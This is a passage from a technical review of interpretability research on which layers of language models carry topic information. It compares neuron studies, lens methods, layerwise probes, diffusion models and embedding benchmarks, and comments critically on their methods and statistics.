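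In a second test, which didn't rely on annotators, the researchers took 100 neurons per layer, removed one word from each of a neuron's 50 strongest examples and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last word had the largest effect, but this effect was smaller in the upper layers, as one would expect if neurons there depend on the wider context.

The two studies mostly label different things. Gurnee and colleagues started from properties of whole texts and looked for neurons that match them, while Geva and colleagues started from random neurons and accepted any pattern without an obvious surface form. Geva and colleagues' semantic examples include sentences that mention a range of times and sentences in which something is part of something else, neither of which is a topic like sport or finance. They also split the training text into sentences, so a neuron could respond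 only to the sentence so far, and they sampled only ten neurons per layer of one small model. Quite possibly, the neurons for French and Go are in the middle layers while those for narrower themes are in higher layers.

But the results of Geva and colleagues do contradict a strict version of the three-part claim, in which topic information fades from the late layers. A neuron's activation depends on a dot product with the residual stream, so if a neuron in the last layer responds to texts about television, the stream must still contain information about that topic there.

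A neuron in the upper layers can respond to a theme and also promote a likely next word. Geva and colleagues multiplied the output weights of each of the same neurons by the model's output matrix to find the token it promotes most, then checked whether this was the actual next token in the neuron's strongest example. The agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. Of the 100 neurons with the most concentrated output, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. The low agreement in the lower layers is harder to interpret, because the test assumes that all layers use the coordinates of the output matrix.

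### What the strongest examples hide

The examples that activate a neuron most can be misleading on their own. When Gurnee and colleagues ran the neuron for "prime factors" over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those 20 would call it a neuron for a German word fragment. The annotators in the earlier study saw 25 examples per neuron, from a corpus of more than 100 million tokens. Their descriptions may well be correct for the strongest activations but uninformative about the rest.

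A neuron can score high on a probe and still respond mostly to something else. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detects the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. On ordinary text, however, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. The score didn't reflect this because the probe's negative examples were random tokens, which rarely include headings. It would be a similar mistake to test a sports neuron against random text but not against a report about a stadium's finances.

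Inspecting a unit also doesn't show whether the model uses it. Removing the unit is a more direct test, but a small effect doesn't mean the unit is unused, because other components can partly compensate. Lad and colleagues cite several studies of this self-repair.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

Looking at neurons shows what a layer responds to and what it adds. A lens instead translates the whole vector at a layer into words. The first one, the logit lens, comes from a 2020 blog post by a writer who uses the name nostalgebraist. It takes the vector at layer $l$, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$:

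$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_l)\, W_U .$$

The result is what the model would predict if every later layer added nothing. Geva and colleagues made a similar measurement in their 16-layer model. In about a third of cases, the model's final top-ranked token already ranked first in the bottom few layers, and this share grew rapidly from layer 10.

The output matrix, though, fits the coordinates of the last layer, and other layers may use different ones. Suppose the matrix scores "loan" by the first of two numbers and "water" by the second, while layer 10 stores finance in the second. The logit lens would show "water" for a finance text. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) documents such failures in several older open models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top-ranked token was often the current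 input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens systematically gave some words too much probability, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small Pythia model and a large one.

The tuned lens adds a translation step. For each layer it learns a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ that convert the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer:

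$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

In the example, a matrix that swaps the two numbers would turn "water" into "loan". Belrose and colleagues train $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the lens's predictions match the model's final probabilities, and they leave the model unchanged. With this lens, the predictions improve smoothly from layer to layer and are better than those of the logit lens at every depth. Part of the apparent late turn towards the next token is therefore a change of coordinates. The vectors align with the output matrix late, but they contain usable information about the next token much earlier.

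The tuned lens is of limited use for studying topic because it learns to discard whatever doesn't affect the current prediction. For example, after "as a matter of", it should predict "fact" whatever the topic is.

The translators do give a hint about how many layers a topic direction might work across. Belrose and colleagues applied each layer's translator to other layers and found only a modest loss at nearby ones. In Pythia 12B, the loss was larger between layers whose vectors vary along different directions (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78). These directions drift gradually from layer to layer and often change sharply at the last one, which is a further reason to doubt that a topic direction from the middle layers would work at the top.

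### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues deleted a layer by letting the residual stream bypass it unchanged, and swapped two neighbouring layers by running layer $l+1$ before layer $l$. They then compared the output probabilities with those of the intact model on text from a corpus of a million tokens.

The models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy, except when the first layer was changed. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the order of operations there seems to matter less than the operations themselves. Swapping the last layer with its neighbour ruined the predictions of Pythia models but left those of GPT-2 largely intact. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is generally more robust because its training randomly switched off parts of the network and each of its layers holds fewer parameters.

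Other measurements support the four stages that Lad and colleagues propose:

1. Joining tokens. Attention in the early layers concentrates on the previous five tokens more than it does later.
2. Building features. Up to about the halfway point, the logit lens hardly gets closer to the final prediction.
3. Turning features into candidate words. Around the halfway point, neurons appear that strongly raise the scores of a few tokens. They are most common at about 85% depth.
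4. Sharpening the prediction. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of a few tokens outnumber those that raise them.

The boundary between the second and third stages is less certain than the list suggests, because it relies partly on the logit lens. If the middle layers use different coordinates from the final layer, the logit lens will show little progress there even if the prediction is improving, and the tuned lens does show improvement. Lad and colleagues also describe the boundary as the point where vectors align more closely with the vocabulary, which fits both results.

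The fourth stage matters most for topic. Lad and colleagues suggest that the final layers may delete features that the prediction no longer needs, which could include topic. Their evidence is the growing number of neurons that lower token scores, but they didn't track whether any feature disappears. In some Pythia models, the prediction becomes less certain in the final layers, perhaps because these neurons correct overconfidence. In Microsoft's Phi models, up to 25% of the neurons in a layer can be of this kind, several times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia.

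### The J-lens and a wide middle band

In July 2026, Gurnee and others introduced the J-lens as part of their work on what they call J-space. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, describe it and apply it to five recent models. The logit and tuned lenses estimate the prediction at the current position, but the J-lens also takes account of later ones. It starts from a matrix that records how a small change in a layer's vector changes the final vectors, averaged over texts and over the current and all later positions:

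$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{JLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(J_l h_l)\big),$$

where $N$ is the model's final normalisation. The words that come out on top are those that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each word $w$, the lens defines a direction $d_l(w)$ at layer $l$, and words rank by how far the vector points along their directions.

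At the last layer, a change at one position affects no other final vector, so under this definition $J_L$ only rescales its input. The normalisation cancels the rescaling, and the J-lens becomes the logit lens. The method itself therefore makes the readings turn towards the next token at the very top.

Gong and colleagues needed to decide which layers to read, so they looked for a region between early layers tied to the input tokens and final layers tied to the next one. They call it a workspace band and located it with five measurements:

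- how often the J-lens's first choice is the actual next token, which rises near the top;
- how far that first choice persists across positions, compared with the same text after shuffling its positions;
- how many independent directions the J-space effectively has at each layer;
- how concentrated the scores are on a few words;
- how similarly two layers arrange their word directions.

For the last of these, let $X_l$ be the matrix of all word directions at layer $l$, minus their mean. The similarity of layers $l$ and $m$ is

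$$\text{CKA}(l,m) = \frac{\lVert X_l^\top X_m \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_l^\top X_l \rVert_F \, \lVert X_m^\top X_m \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. A run of layers with high values for every pair suggests a region that works in one consistent way.

| Model | Layers | Band | Share of layers | Relative depth |
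|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4–29 | 81% | 0.13–0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 6–44 | 81% | 0.13–0.92 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 6–37 | 80% | 0.15–0.93 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 64 | 8–59 | 81% | 0.13–0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 34–75 | 53% | 0.43–0.94 |

In four of the five models, the band covers all but the ends of the stack, from well inside the first third to about three quarters of the way through the last third. In the fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, it begins near the halfway point. The upper edge varies much less and is always between 0.91 and 0.94 of the stack's depth. This is also where Lad and colleagues find neurons lowering token scores become dominant. Neurons that promote next tokens appear at about 0.5, so for almost half the stack they work on vectors that still hold other readable content.

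Gong and colleagues judged the edges from several curves rather than calculating them with a formula, although they fixed them before looking at their task results. The persistence measure is also less informative about topic than its name suggests. It detects content that lasts for a stretch and then changes, which might be a subtopic, an entity or a phrase. Because it compares each text with a shuffled version of itself, a signal that stayed exactly the same from the first word to the last would survive the shuffling and score no higher than the baseline.

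Individual readings confirm that the late layers hold more than the next token. One prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the expected continuation is "event horizon". At layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B (relative depth 0.75), the J-lens ranks "black" eighth among all tokens, apparently because the model has inferred that the object is a black hole. Gong and colleagues extend the lens to whole phrases by comparing the layer's vector with the vector the model produces for each candidate phrase. At layer 17 of the same model, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd for a sarcastic remark and 4,930th for the same words in a sincere context. Irony, like topic, is a property of the passage rather than of any single word, but this example is hand-picked.

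Their larger test used 2,400 prompts that each required the model to infer an unstated concept. The right concept reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases on average with the J-lens, and in 54.5% with the R-lens, a variant from August 2026 meant to be more faithful in early layers. So how much a layer appears to contain still depends on the lens. A prompt counted as a success if the concept reached the top ten at any one layer in the band, so these figures don't show that a concept stays readable from layer to layer.

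The wording of the prompts also made a large difference. The researchers put 1,518 of the prompts into three forms that asked for the same answer. In Qwen3 14B, the first token of the concept reached the top ten in 3.5%, 10.8% or 18.5% of cases, depending on the form. In Gemma 3 12B, the range was 63 to 72%. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen may not consistently form the concept under these prompts, but the numbers would be the same if the concept were present and the lens missed it.

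They also tested whether the models use what the lens reveals. When they replaced the inferred concept's direction with another concept's, the answer that fits the new concept entered the top ten in 28 to 61% of trials, depending on the model and the lens. Random directions of the same size did so in at most 5%. So at least some of these directions affect the output, which cannot be established by inspecting neurons.

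"Loan" may rank high at a middle layer because the text is about finance, or because that particular word is likely to occur soon. The J-lens ranks words by their effect on the output, so it can't be used to distinguish these explanations. A classifier trained on topic labels at least predicts the topic directly.

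## Classifiers trained to name a text's topic at each layer

Training a probe on topic labels at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. If the middle layers hold topic information best, accuracy should rise through the early layers, peak in the middle and fall towards the last layers.

### Fitting the same classifier at every layer

The researcher pools each text's token vectors at every layer, trains a separate linear probe for each layer and tests it on other texts. Researchers often use five-fold cross-validation, which splits the texts into five parts and trains five probes, each on four parts and tested on the fifth, so every text is tested once. The texts, labels and type of classifier are the same for every layer, so differences in accuracy should come from the layer.

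One thing doesn't stay the same automatically. A vector in a model of 8 billion parameters typically has about 4,000 numbers, and with only 2,000 texts many different probes fit the training data perfectly. To choose among them, logistic regression usually adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ on large weights. Suppose that the vectors at layer 24 are the same as those at layer 4 but ten times longer. The probe can then produce the same scores with weights a tenth of the size, and pays a hundredth of the penalty:

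$$W h = \tfrac{W}{10}\,(10h), \qquad \lambda \left\lVert \tfrac{W}{10} \right\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{100}\,\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 .$$

Residual vectors grow with depth, so the same regularization strength $\lambda$ constrains late probes less than early ones, which may raise or lower the late probes' accuracy. Either rescaling each layer's vectors to the same spread or tuning $\lambda$ separately for each layer solves this problem.

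### How much the vocabulary gives away

Single words are a much better guide to a text's topic than to whether a statement is true. A text that contains "striker", "league" and "penalty" is probably about sport, whatever order the words come in. High probe accuracy at layer 15 is therefore weak evidence that the model has computed the topic by that layer, and the probe needs to be more accurate than a classifier that uses only word counts.

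The embedding layer provides nearly the same comparison. Before the first attention block, each token's vector depends only on the token itself (and in some models on its position, which matters little here). If token $w$ occurs $c_w$ times in a text of $n$ tokens and has the embedding $e_w$, the mean-pooled vector and the probe's scores are

$$\bar h_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w c_w e_w, \qquad W\bar h_0 + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w c_w\,(W e_w) + b .$$

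This is a word-count classifier in which each word's weight must be $We_w$. It can't use word order or context, so vocabulary alone is enough to reach whatever accuracy it gets.

The restriction on the weights can even help. Suppose "striker" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2) and "midfielder" has (0.9, 0.3), and the training texts mention strikers but no midfielders. A word-count classifier learns nothing about "midfielder". A probe that has learned the weights (2, −1) for sport gives "striker" a score of 1.8 and "midfielder" a score of 1.5, because their embeddings are similar. The embedding layer may therefore beat word counts when there are few labelled texts. When there are many, word counts may do better because each word can have its own weight, so both results are worth reporting.

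Another check is to test a model with random weights. Such a model still gives each word its own embedding, so the average of a text's embeddings roughly preserves its word counts. This may explain why the random network in *Deep de Finetti* scored fairly well on Wikipedia.

These baselines change how we read a layerwise accuracy curve. If the embedding layer scores 90%, a middle layer 95% and the last layer 94%, the model's processing has halved the error rate by the middle layer, and the middle and last layers differ by only one percentage point.

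### Late peaks in diffusion language models

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) probed every layer of several diffusion language models. Their test set was AG News, a standard collection of short news items in four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology). A diffusion language model starts from a text made up entirely of masks and fills them in over many steps, working on all positions in parallel. It is trained to restore hidden tokens rather than predict the next one, so each position can use words on both sides. One of the models, Dream, is a hybrid because its developers fine-tuned it from Qwen2.5, an ordinary next-token model.

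The researchers masked half the tokens in each of 2,000 texts, repeated this with three random choices of tokens, and averaged the resulting vectors over each text. They fitted logistic regression to predict each text's topic, using five-fold cross-validation. Accuracy peaked at 79.1% in layer 11 of MDLM, 95.3% in layer 23 of Dream and 95.7% in layer 28 of LLaDA, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The researchers number layers from 0, so layer 11 is the last of MDLM's 12. The other two peaks are at relative depths of 0.82 and 0.88, so all three are in the last third of their model's layers.

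Zhou and colleagues also measured sentiment, using film reviews, and found that the peaks came earlier in the same three models, at layers 8, 17 and 23. They suggest that topic needs deeper processing because it is a more global property, spread over many tokens.

That explanation isn't entirely convincing. Averaging collects evidence from many tokens at any depth, including the embedding layer, and sentiment might need more processing than topic because of phrases like "not good". Masking may explain the result better. A masked position contains no word in the lowest layer, but higher layers contain the model's prediction of the missing word, which is further evidence of the topic. News items of a few dozen words lose more from masking than long film reviews do, so the topic probe would benefit more from these predictions, and from the late layers, where they are best. Running the same probes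 on unmasked text would test this.

The late peaks also fit poorly with the idea that word choice replaces topic information near the top. Zhou and colleagues applied a logit lens to the same models and found that the intermediate predictions began to match the final tokens abruptly, at layer 22 in Dream and layer 26 in LLaDA. Topic accuracy peaked slightly later, at layers 23 and 28. A layer's predictions can evidently match the final tokens while the layer still separates topics as well as any layer below it.

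How high the peaks stand above their surroundings is unknown, since the paper gives only the best score for topic. It does give a range of layers for sentiment, and there the curves are very flat at the top:

| Model | Layers | Layer 0 | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM (124M parameters) | 12 | 80.9% | 84.7% (layer 8) | 84.4% |
| SEDD (124M) | 12 | 81.5% | 83.2% (layer 11) | 83.2% |
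| Dream (7B) | 28 | 88.5% | 98.2% (layer 17) | 98.0% |
| LLaDA (8B) | 32 | 86.4% | 98.1% (layer 23) | 97.9% |

Dream's best layer beats its last by 0.2 points, or four texts in 2,000. If the two probes disagreed on only 40 texts, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about six. So it would be a mistake to conclude that sentiment is at its clearest in layer 17 and then fades. The topic peaks deserve the same caution, as an accuracy of 95% on 2,000 texts has a sampling error of about half a point. (The paper also doesn't mention keeping the three masked copies of a text in the same fold. If some copies were in the training folds and another in the test fold, the probe could partly recognise the text, which would inflate the scores.)

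A classifier trained on layer 0 does surprisingly well on sentiment, even with half the words masked. Layer 0 is probably the output of the first block, not the embedding table, because the 12-layer model's layers are numbered 0 to 11. The paper doesn't report layer 0 results for topic, so it is unclear how much of LLaDA's 95.7% could be reached from vocabulary alone.

In SEDD, the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment drops from 81.5% in layer 0 to 77.8% in layer 4, then recovers. Since accuracy recovers, the information was probably still present in the layers where it dipped, but in a form that the probe couldn't fully extract. A similar dip in topic accuracy would not by itself show that the model had lost topic information.

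The researchers also followed topic-related SAE features while MDLM generated text in 1,024 steps. At layer 7, the deepest layer they tracked, these features completed half of their growth by step 22, while sentiment features took 232 steps. The topic of MDLM's text therefore seems to be set almost immediately, even though a probe identifies topic best at the last layer. In Dream, by contrast, topic features emerge only in the final quarter of the steps.

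### Topic models built on different layers

Topic modelling groups documents without labels, which researchers use only to score the result. It is a less direct test than a probe, but it can use the same layers. Li, Abaskohi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models*, prompt a small language model for one word that captures a document's theme. They take the probabilities of the possible answers within a 2,000-word vocabulary and train a topic model to reproduce them from the language model's vector at the last position.

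They compared three layers of ERNIE-4.5-0.3B, a small model from Baidu, on the 20 Newsgroups collection of forum posts. Their score, purity, matches each newsgroup with the topic that fits it best and measures how well the two sets of documents agree. It was .501 at layer 6, .512 at layer 12 and .520 at the final layer. (The paper calls layer 6 the middle and layer 12 three-quarter depth, but no single number of layers fits both descriptions.)

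Layer 6 and the final layer differ by only .019. Each figure averages 20 runs, but Li and colleagues report no significance test of the difference. Raising the number of topics from 25 to 75 improves the final-layer score by .026. Training the topic model to reproduce word counts, with the standard loss for that task, lowers the score by .088. A conventional topic model that receives only word counts scores .356, well below any of the three layers. The middle layer's disadvantage is clearer when a language model rates how well the words in each topic belong together. On a scale from 1 to 3, layer 6 scores 2.68 and the final layer scores 2.86.

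The experiment's design also favours the final layer. The topic model has to reproduce the language model's next-token probabilities, which the language model computes from the final vector, as Li and colleagues point out. The prompt asks for a one-word theme, so the next token is the topic. Late layers should therefore keep the topic here even if they keep only what is needed to predict the next token. We can't infer from this result whether they also keep it at the end of an ordinary sentence.

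BERTopic, a popular topic-modelling tool, turns documents into vectors, groups similar vectors and describes each group by its characteristic words. Koterwa and Świtała (2025), in *Enhancing BERTopic with Intermediate Layer Representations*, tested it with vectors from different layers of all-mpnet-base-v2, a sentence encoder trained to produce one good vector per text rather than to predict the next word. They tried the embedding layer, the last layer, the second-to-last layer and several combinations of layers, but no single middle layer.

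On 20 Newsgroups, the mean-pooled embedding layer produced the most coherent topics, scoring .144 against .141 for the last layer. Coherence measures whether a topic's top words tend to occur together, on a scale from −1 to 1. On United Nations debates, the embedding layer scored .070 against .035. After Koterwa and Świtała removed very common words such as "the" and "of", the embedding layer no longer came first on any dataset, and on 20 Newsgroups it scored .163 against .164 for the last layer. They suggest that common words disturb the higher layers more.

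Coherence is higher for topics whose words often occur together, so it favors methods that group documents by vocabulary. It doesn't show that the groups match anyone's labels. Still, a layer with no context can score about as high as the top of the network, as expected from the word-count argument. In the same experiment, coherence depended heavily on pooling. When the researchers took only the vector of a special token that opens every text, coherence at the embedding layer fell from .144 to .010. That token has the same embedding in every document, so it carries no information about any of them until attention adds information from other tokens.

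| Model | Data | Pooling | Best layer | Margin over the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | AG News, half masked | Mean | 11 (numbered 0–11) | None, it is the final layer |
| Dream | AG News, half masked | Mean | 23 (0–27) | Not reported |
| LLaDA | AG News, half masked | Mean | 28 (0–31) | Not reported |
| ERNIE-4.5-0.3B | 20 Newsgroups | Last position, after a theme prompt | Final | None; layer 6 is .019 lower in purity |
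| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 20 Newsgroups | Mean | Embedding | .003 in coherence |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 20 Newsgroups without common words | Mean | Final | None; the embedding layer is .001 lower |

The best layer is never in the middle third in the table's six rows, but two of those rows include no middle layers. ERNIE is the only pure next-token model in the table, and it was prompted for the theme. For next-token models on ordinary text, *Deep de Finetti* found earlier and later layers about equally good, which fits a plateau better than a peak at any layer.

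### Where in the text the probe reads

Experiments on simpler meanings find peaks in the early and middle layers, which may explain why pooling could move the best layer. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, gave the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B short phrases such as "An apple" and trained classifiers to predict properties of the object, such as whether it is edible. Accuracy was highest in layers 2 to 7 for these properties, in layers 8 to 12 for relations between two things (such as whether an object is likely to be found in a certain place), and in layers 10 to 15, around the middle of the model, for analogies between two pairs of things. After these peaks, accuracy for single objects and simple relations gradually declined, with a slight recovery for single objects in the last layers.

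None of these properties is a topic, and the phrases are too short to have much of one. Topic should be readable in the early layers, along with "edible", if it behaves like a sum of word meanings, but in later layers if it depends on relations between words.

Bogdan then added the same filler of about 100 words after each phrase and trained the classifiers on the vector of the last word, "explore". The classifiers still did well above chance, but the best layers were deeper. In the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, the information from the phrase was clearest around layer 35, a relative depth of 0.44. Filler placed before the phrase made almost no difference. Bogdan doubts that the shift reflects greater abstraction, since the classifiers were still recovering a simple fact from the first sentence.

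A simpler explanation is that information takes several layers to move between tokens. The vector for "explore" starts out the same in every text, so any information it contains about apples must have arrived through attention. A probe on mean-pooled vectors can read the apple token directly and may succeed several layers earlier. The best layer in a study that averages the vectors is therefore not fully comparable with the best layer in a study that uses the last token.

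The filler design would also make a good topic test, because it removes the vocabulary baseline. When every text ends with the same sentence, a probe on the last token can do no better than chance at the embedding layer. The ERNIE experiment comes close to this design if its inputs all end with the same tokens, as is usual for chat models. In that case, nearly all of the topic information available at the last position in the final layer was already there by layer 6.

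Accuracy curves can also differ between models of different sizes. In the 70B model, accuracy for relations and analogies peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33. The 3B model did not show this pattern. A curve from a small model may therefore not apply to a large one, even when plotted against relative depth.

### Readable topics and used topics

A successful probe shows that the topic is readable at a layer, but the model may not use that information. Suppose all later layers read the residual stream through a matrix $M$, and let $d$ be the topic direction. If $Md = 0$, changing the residual stream along $d$ would not alter the output, even if a probe could name every topic correctly from that direction.

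Any layer on the plateau will do for sorting documents by topic, because the information only needs to be readable. But changing the topic of what a model writes requires knowing which layers the rest of the network responds to.

Zhou and colleagues compared probe accuracy with the effect of interventions for sentiment. They shifted sentiment-related SAE features in three adjacent layers of MDLM while it generated text, and measured how much the share of positive texts changed. Using layers 5 to 7, the share ranged from 1.8% to 76.0%, a swing of 74.2 points. Using layers 9 to 11, the swing was only 59.8 points. They describe this as a stark dissociation, because probe accuracy is highest in the upper layers. But the probe scores differ very little, and layers 7 and 10 have the same accuracy of 84.0%. The experiment shows that probe accuracy can be nearly flat over a range of layers where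 the effect of an intervention changes a lot.

Zhou and colleagues explain the advantage of MDLM's earlier layers by their distance from the output, since a change made there passes through more blocks, which can amplify it. SEDD has the same architecture and training data as MDLM but a different training loss, and its pattern is reversed, with a swing of 90.8 points for layers 8 to 10 and only 38.8 for layers 5 to 7. Distance to the output therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to the loss. LLaDA doesn't fit that account neatly. Its loss is of the same kind as MDLM's, yet the strongest effect came from layer 26 of 32, which is on the plateau where the sentiment probe also does well.

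Intervening on layers 5 to 7 of MDLM shifted topic by a reported 100 points, enough to make every generated text a sports text. The topic probe scored best at layer 11, so complete control of the topic doesn't require intervening at the layer where it is most readable. It is unclear whether layers 9 to 11 would work equally well, because the comparison of depths covered only sentiment.

Fine-tuning a model to classify news makes the topic label its required output, so the topic has to be both readable and used near the final layer. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned for AG News and three other tasks. They took the vector at the token just before the label, after the second-to-last block, and replaced it with a reconstruction from at most 20 learned concepts. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters,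 the predicted label stayed the same for 97% of texts on average over the four tasks. Removing a single concept changed the label in 12% of the texts where that concept was active. This is evidence that the last block uses the information in these concepts, which a probe can't provide, but it covers only that block and models whose training rewarded such use. A late topic peak in a fine-tuned classifier would be expected from its training and wouldn't show where the original language model held the topic.

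## Text embeddings and geometry, layer by layer

A text embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. Search tools compare embeddings directly, without training a classifier for each topic. This is a harder test of a layer than a probe, because a probe can pick out the few directions that carry the topic, while the distance between two embeddings depends on every direction in the vector.

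A layer can keep the topic and still be a poor embedding, because the distance between two texts also depends on the other information in their vectors. Suppose a late layer stores the topic in one number and information about the next word in another. Two sports texts have the vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5), and a finance text has (−1, 5). A probe can separate the topics perfectly using only the first number, but the first sports text is 2 away from the finance text and 10 away from the other sports text.

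### The best layer for embeddings

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection of embedding tests. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, the bidirectional encoder BERT, and Mamba, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The improvement was 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

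Some intermediate layer scores highest on nearly every task, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If all the layers of a 24-layer model were equally good, the final layer would come first on only one task in 24, on average. The size of the improvement is better evidence, and so is the average score across all tasks, which is high in the middle layers and lower at the end.

Training incentives alone wouldn't predict a drop of up to 16% at the final layer, and probe accuracy tends to stay flat across layers. As the two-number example shows, both results could be correct if the final layer keeps the information but adds large components for the next token that distort distances. But MTEB's classification tasks also train a small classifier on each layer's embeddings, as probes do, so distorted distances can't be the full explanation.

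### Prompt entropy and the compression argument

Skean and colleagues explain the strength of the middle layers by compression, which they measure with prompt entropy. Let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors of one text at one layer, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. Each eigenvalue is the amount of squared length that the tokens have along one of a set of perpendicular directions. With $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ for the share of direction $i$, the prompt entropy is

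$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

This is the standard case of a more general formula. If a text has four tokens whose vectors are perpendicular to each other and equally long, each direction has a share of 1/4 and the entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If all four vectors are the same, one direction has the whole share and the entropy is 0.

In Pythia, prompt entropy falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the output. Skean and colleagues argue that the middle layers make good embeddings because they discard low-level noise and keep what matters about the text. This fits the three-part claim well, because if every token of a match report had a large "sport" component, the token vectors would be similar and the entropy would be low.

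Several of their results support a link between entropy and the content of the text. Entropy in the middle layers of Pythia 410M falls sharply when a text repeats the same tokens. The middle-layer dip in entropy deepens during training and is more pronounced in larger Pythia models. An image model that predicts the next patch has the same dip and is most accurate in its middle layers. Four image transformers that don't predict patches in order instead become steadily more accurate up to the last layer. Predicting a sequence in order may therefore cause both the dip and the middle-layer peak in accuracy.

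Other results in the same paper are evidence against compression as the reason. BERT's entropy stays high throughout, but its intermediate layers also outperform its final layer. Skean and colleagues measured two versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had fine-tuned to produce embeddings. Both were less sensitive to typing errors than the original model, but one had higher prompt entropy and the other had lower. One of the paper's theorems also suggests that compressing tokens too strongly makes different texts harder to tell apart.

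They report strong correlations between performance and all their measures, including entropy, across the layers of Pythia 410M. But any two smooth curves that bend near the middle of a couple of dozen layers will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other.

### A dip at mid-depth

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found weak embeddings in the same region. They studied pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two embedding models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Gemma 3.

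Their main test uses triplets of an anchor sentence $a$, a paraphrase $p$ and a distractor $d$ that repeats most of the anchor's words but means something else. In one triplet the anchor is "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes". The paraphrase has individuals positioned close to the table, and the distractor changes "open" to "closed". After scaling each sentence vector to length 1, they count a success when

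$$D(a,p) < \min\{D(a,d),\, D(p,d)\},$$

where $D$ is the distance between two sentences. If the three distances were in random order, the success rate would be one third. One dataset, CounterFact, provided 125,000 triplets about facts such as where a person comes from. The other, SugarCrepe++, consists of 4,752 image captions with altered objects, attributes or relations.

With mean pooling, the success rate often falls briefly in the middle layers, then recovers and levels off. With the last token, it stays flat or rises slowly over the same layers. Mean pooling generally does better than the last token, most clearly on CounterFact. Instruction-tuned and pretrained models perform about equally up to mid-depth, after which the instruction-tuned models improve faster. The embedding models are nearly perfect on CounterFact but still fail on many captions where only an attribute or a relation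 has changed.

To measure surface form, Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the input token at each position. Accuracy starts high in the early layers, falls to its lowest around mid-depth, then partly recovers before falling again near the end. This supports one part of the usual account, since word identity is hardest to read in the middle. But the probe has to map each vector back to the model's input embeddings and learns that map from only about 150,000 tokens, so a middle layer that stores word identity in a very different form would also score badly.

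Scores on most MTEB task types dip at 40 to 60% relative depth, where entropy is lowest or has just begun to rise, instead of showing the expected gain in meaning. The best layers are usually among the last few, though often not the very last. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the strongest embeddings form after the compressed region. In the embedding model built on Gemma 3, which lets every token attend to the whole text, scores dip similarly although entropy stays roughly constant, so low entropy isn't necessary for the dip.

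The triplet test, however, is a poor test of topic. Sentences about open and closed pizza boxes have the same topic, so a layer that represented only topic would place all three sentences at the same point and fail the test. Poor triplet scores in the middle layers are therefore compatible with a very strong topic signal there.

Another experiment in the paper is more relevant to topic. For 500 news articles, the researchers had a language model write a distractor that reuses the article's words but gives no hint of its topic. They scored the distractor and the true summary with BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, here using vectors from layer 40 of the encoder DeBERTa-XLarge. The distractor scored at least as high as the true summary in 64% of cases. Shared words can therefore outweigh topic when token vectors are compared, even in a late layer. But matching individual tokens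 inherently favours shared words, so an embedding of the whole text might do better.

### Clustering and the other task types

The average over 32 tasks mostly measures things other than topic. MTEB's nine similarity tasks measure how close two sentences are in meaning, which often depends on details. Other tasks concern duplicate questions, toxic comments or emotions. The six clustering tasks are closest to topic, because they require grouping items from collections such as arXiv, Reddit and 20 Newsgroups by category.

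| Task type | Tasks in Skean and colleagues | Change with depth in Rizwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 6 | Generally improves, with jumps between layers |
| Classification | 10 | Rises, dips in the middle, recovers |
| Pair classification | 3 | Rises, dips in the middle, recovers |
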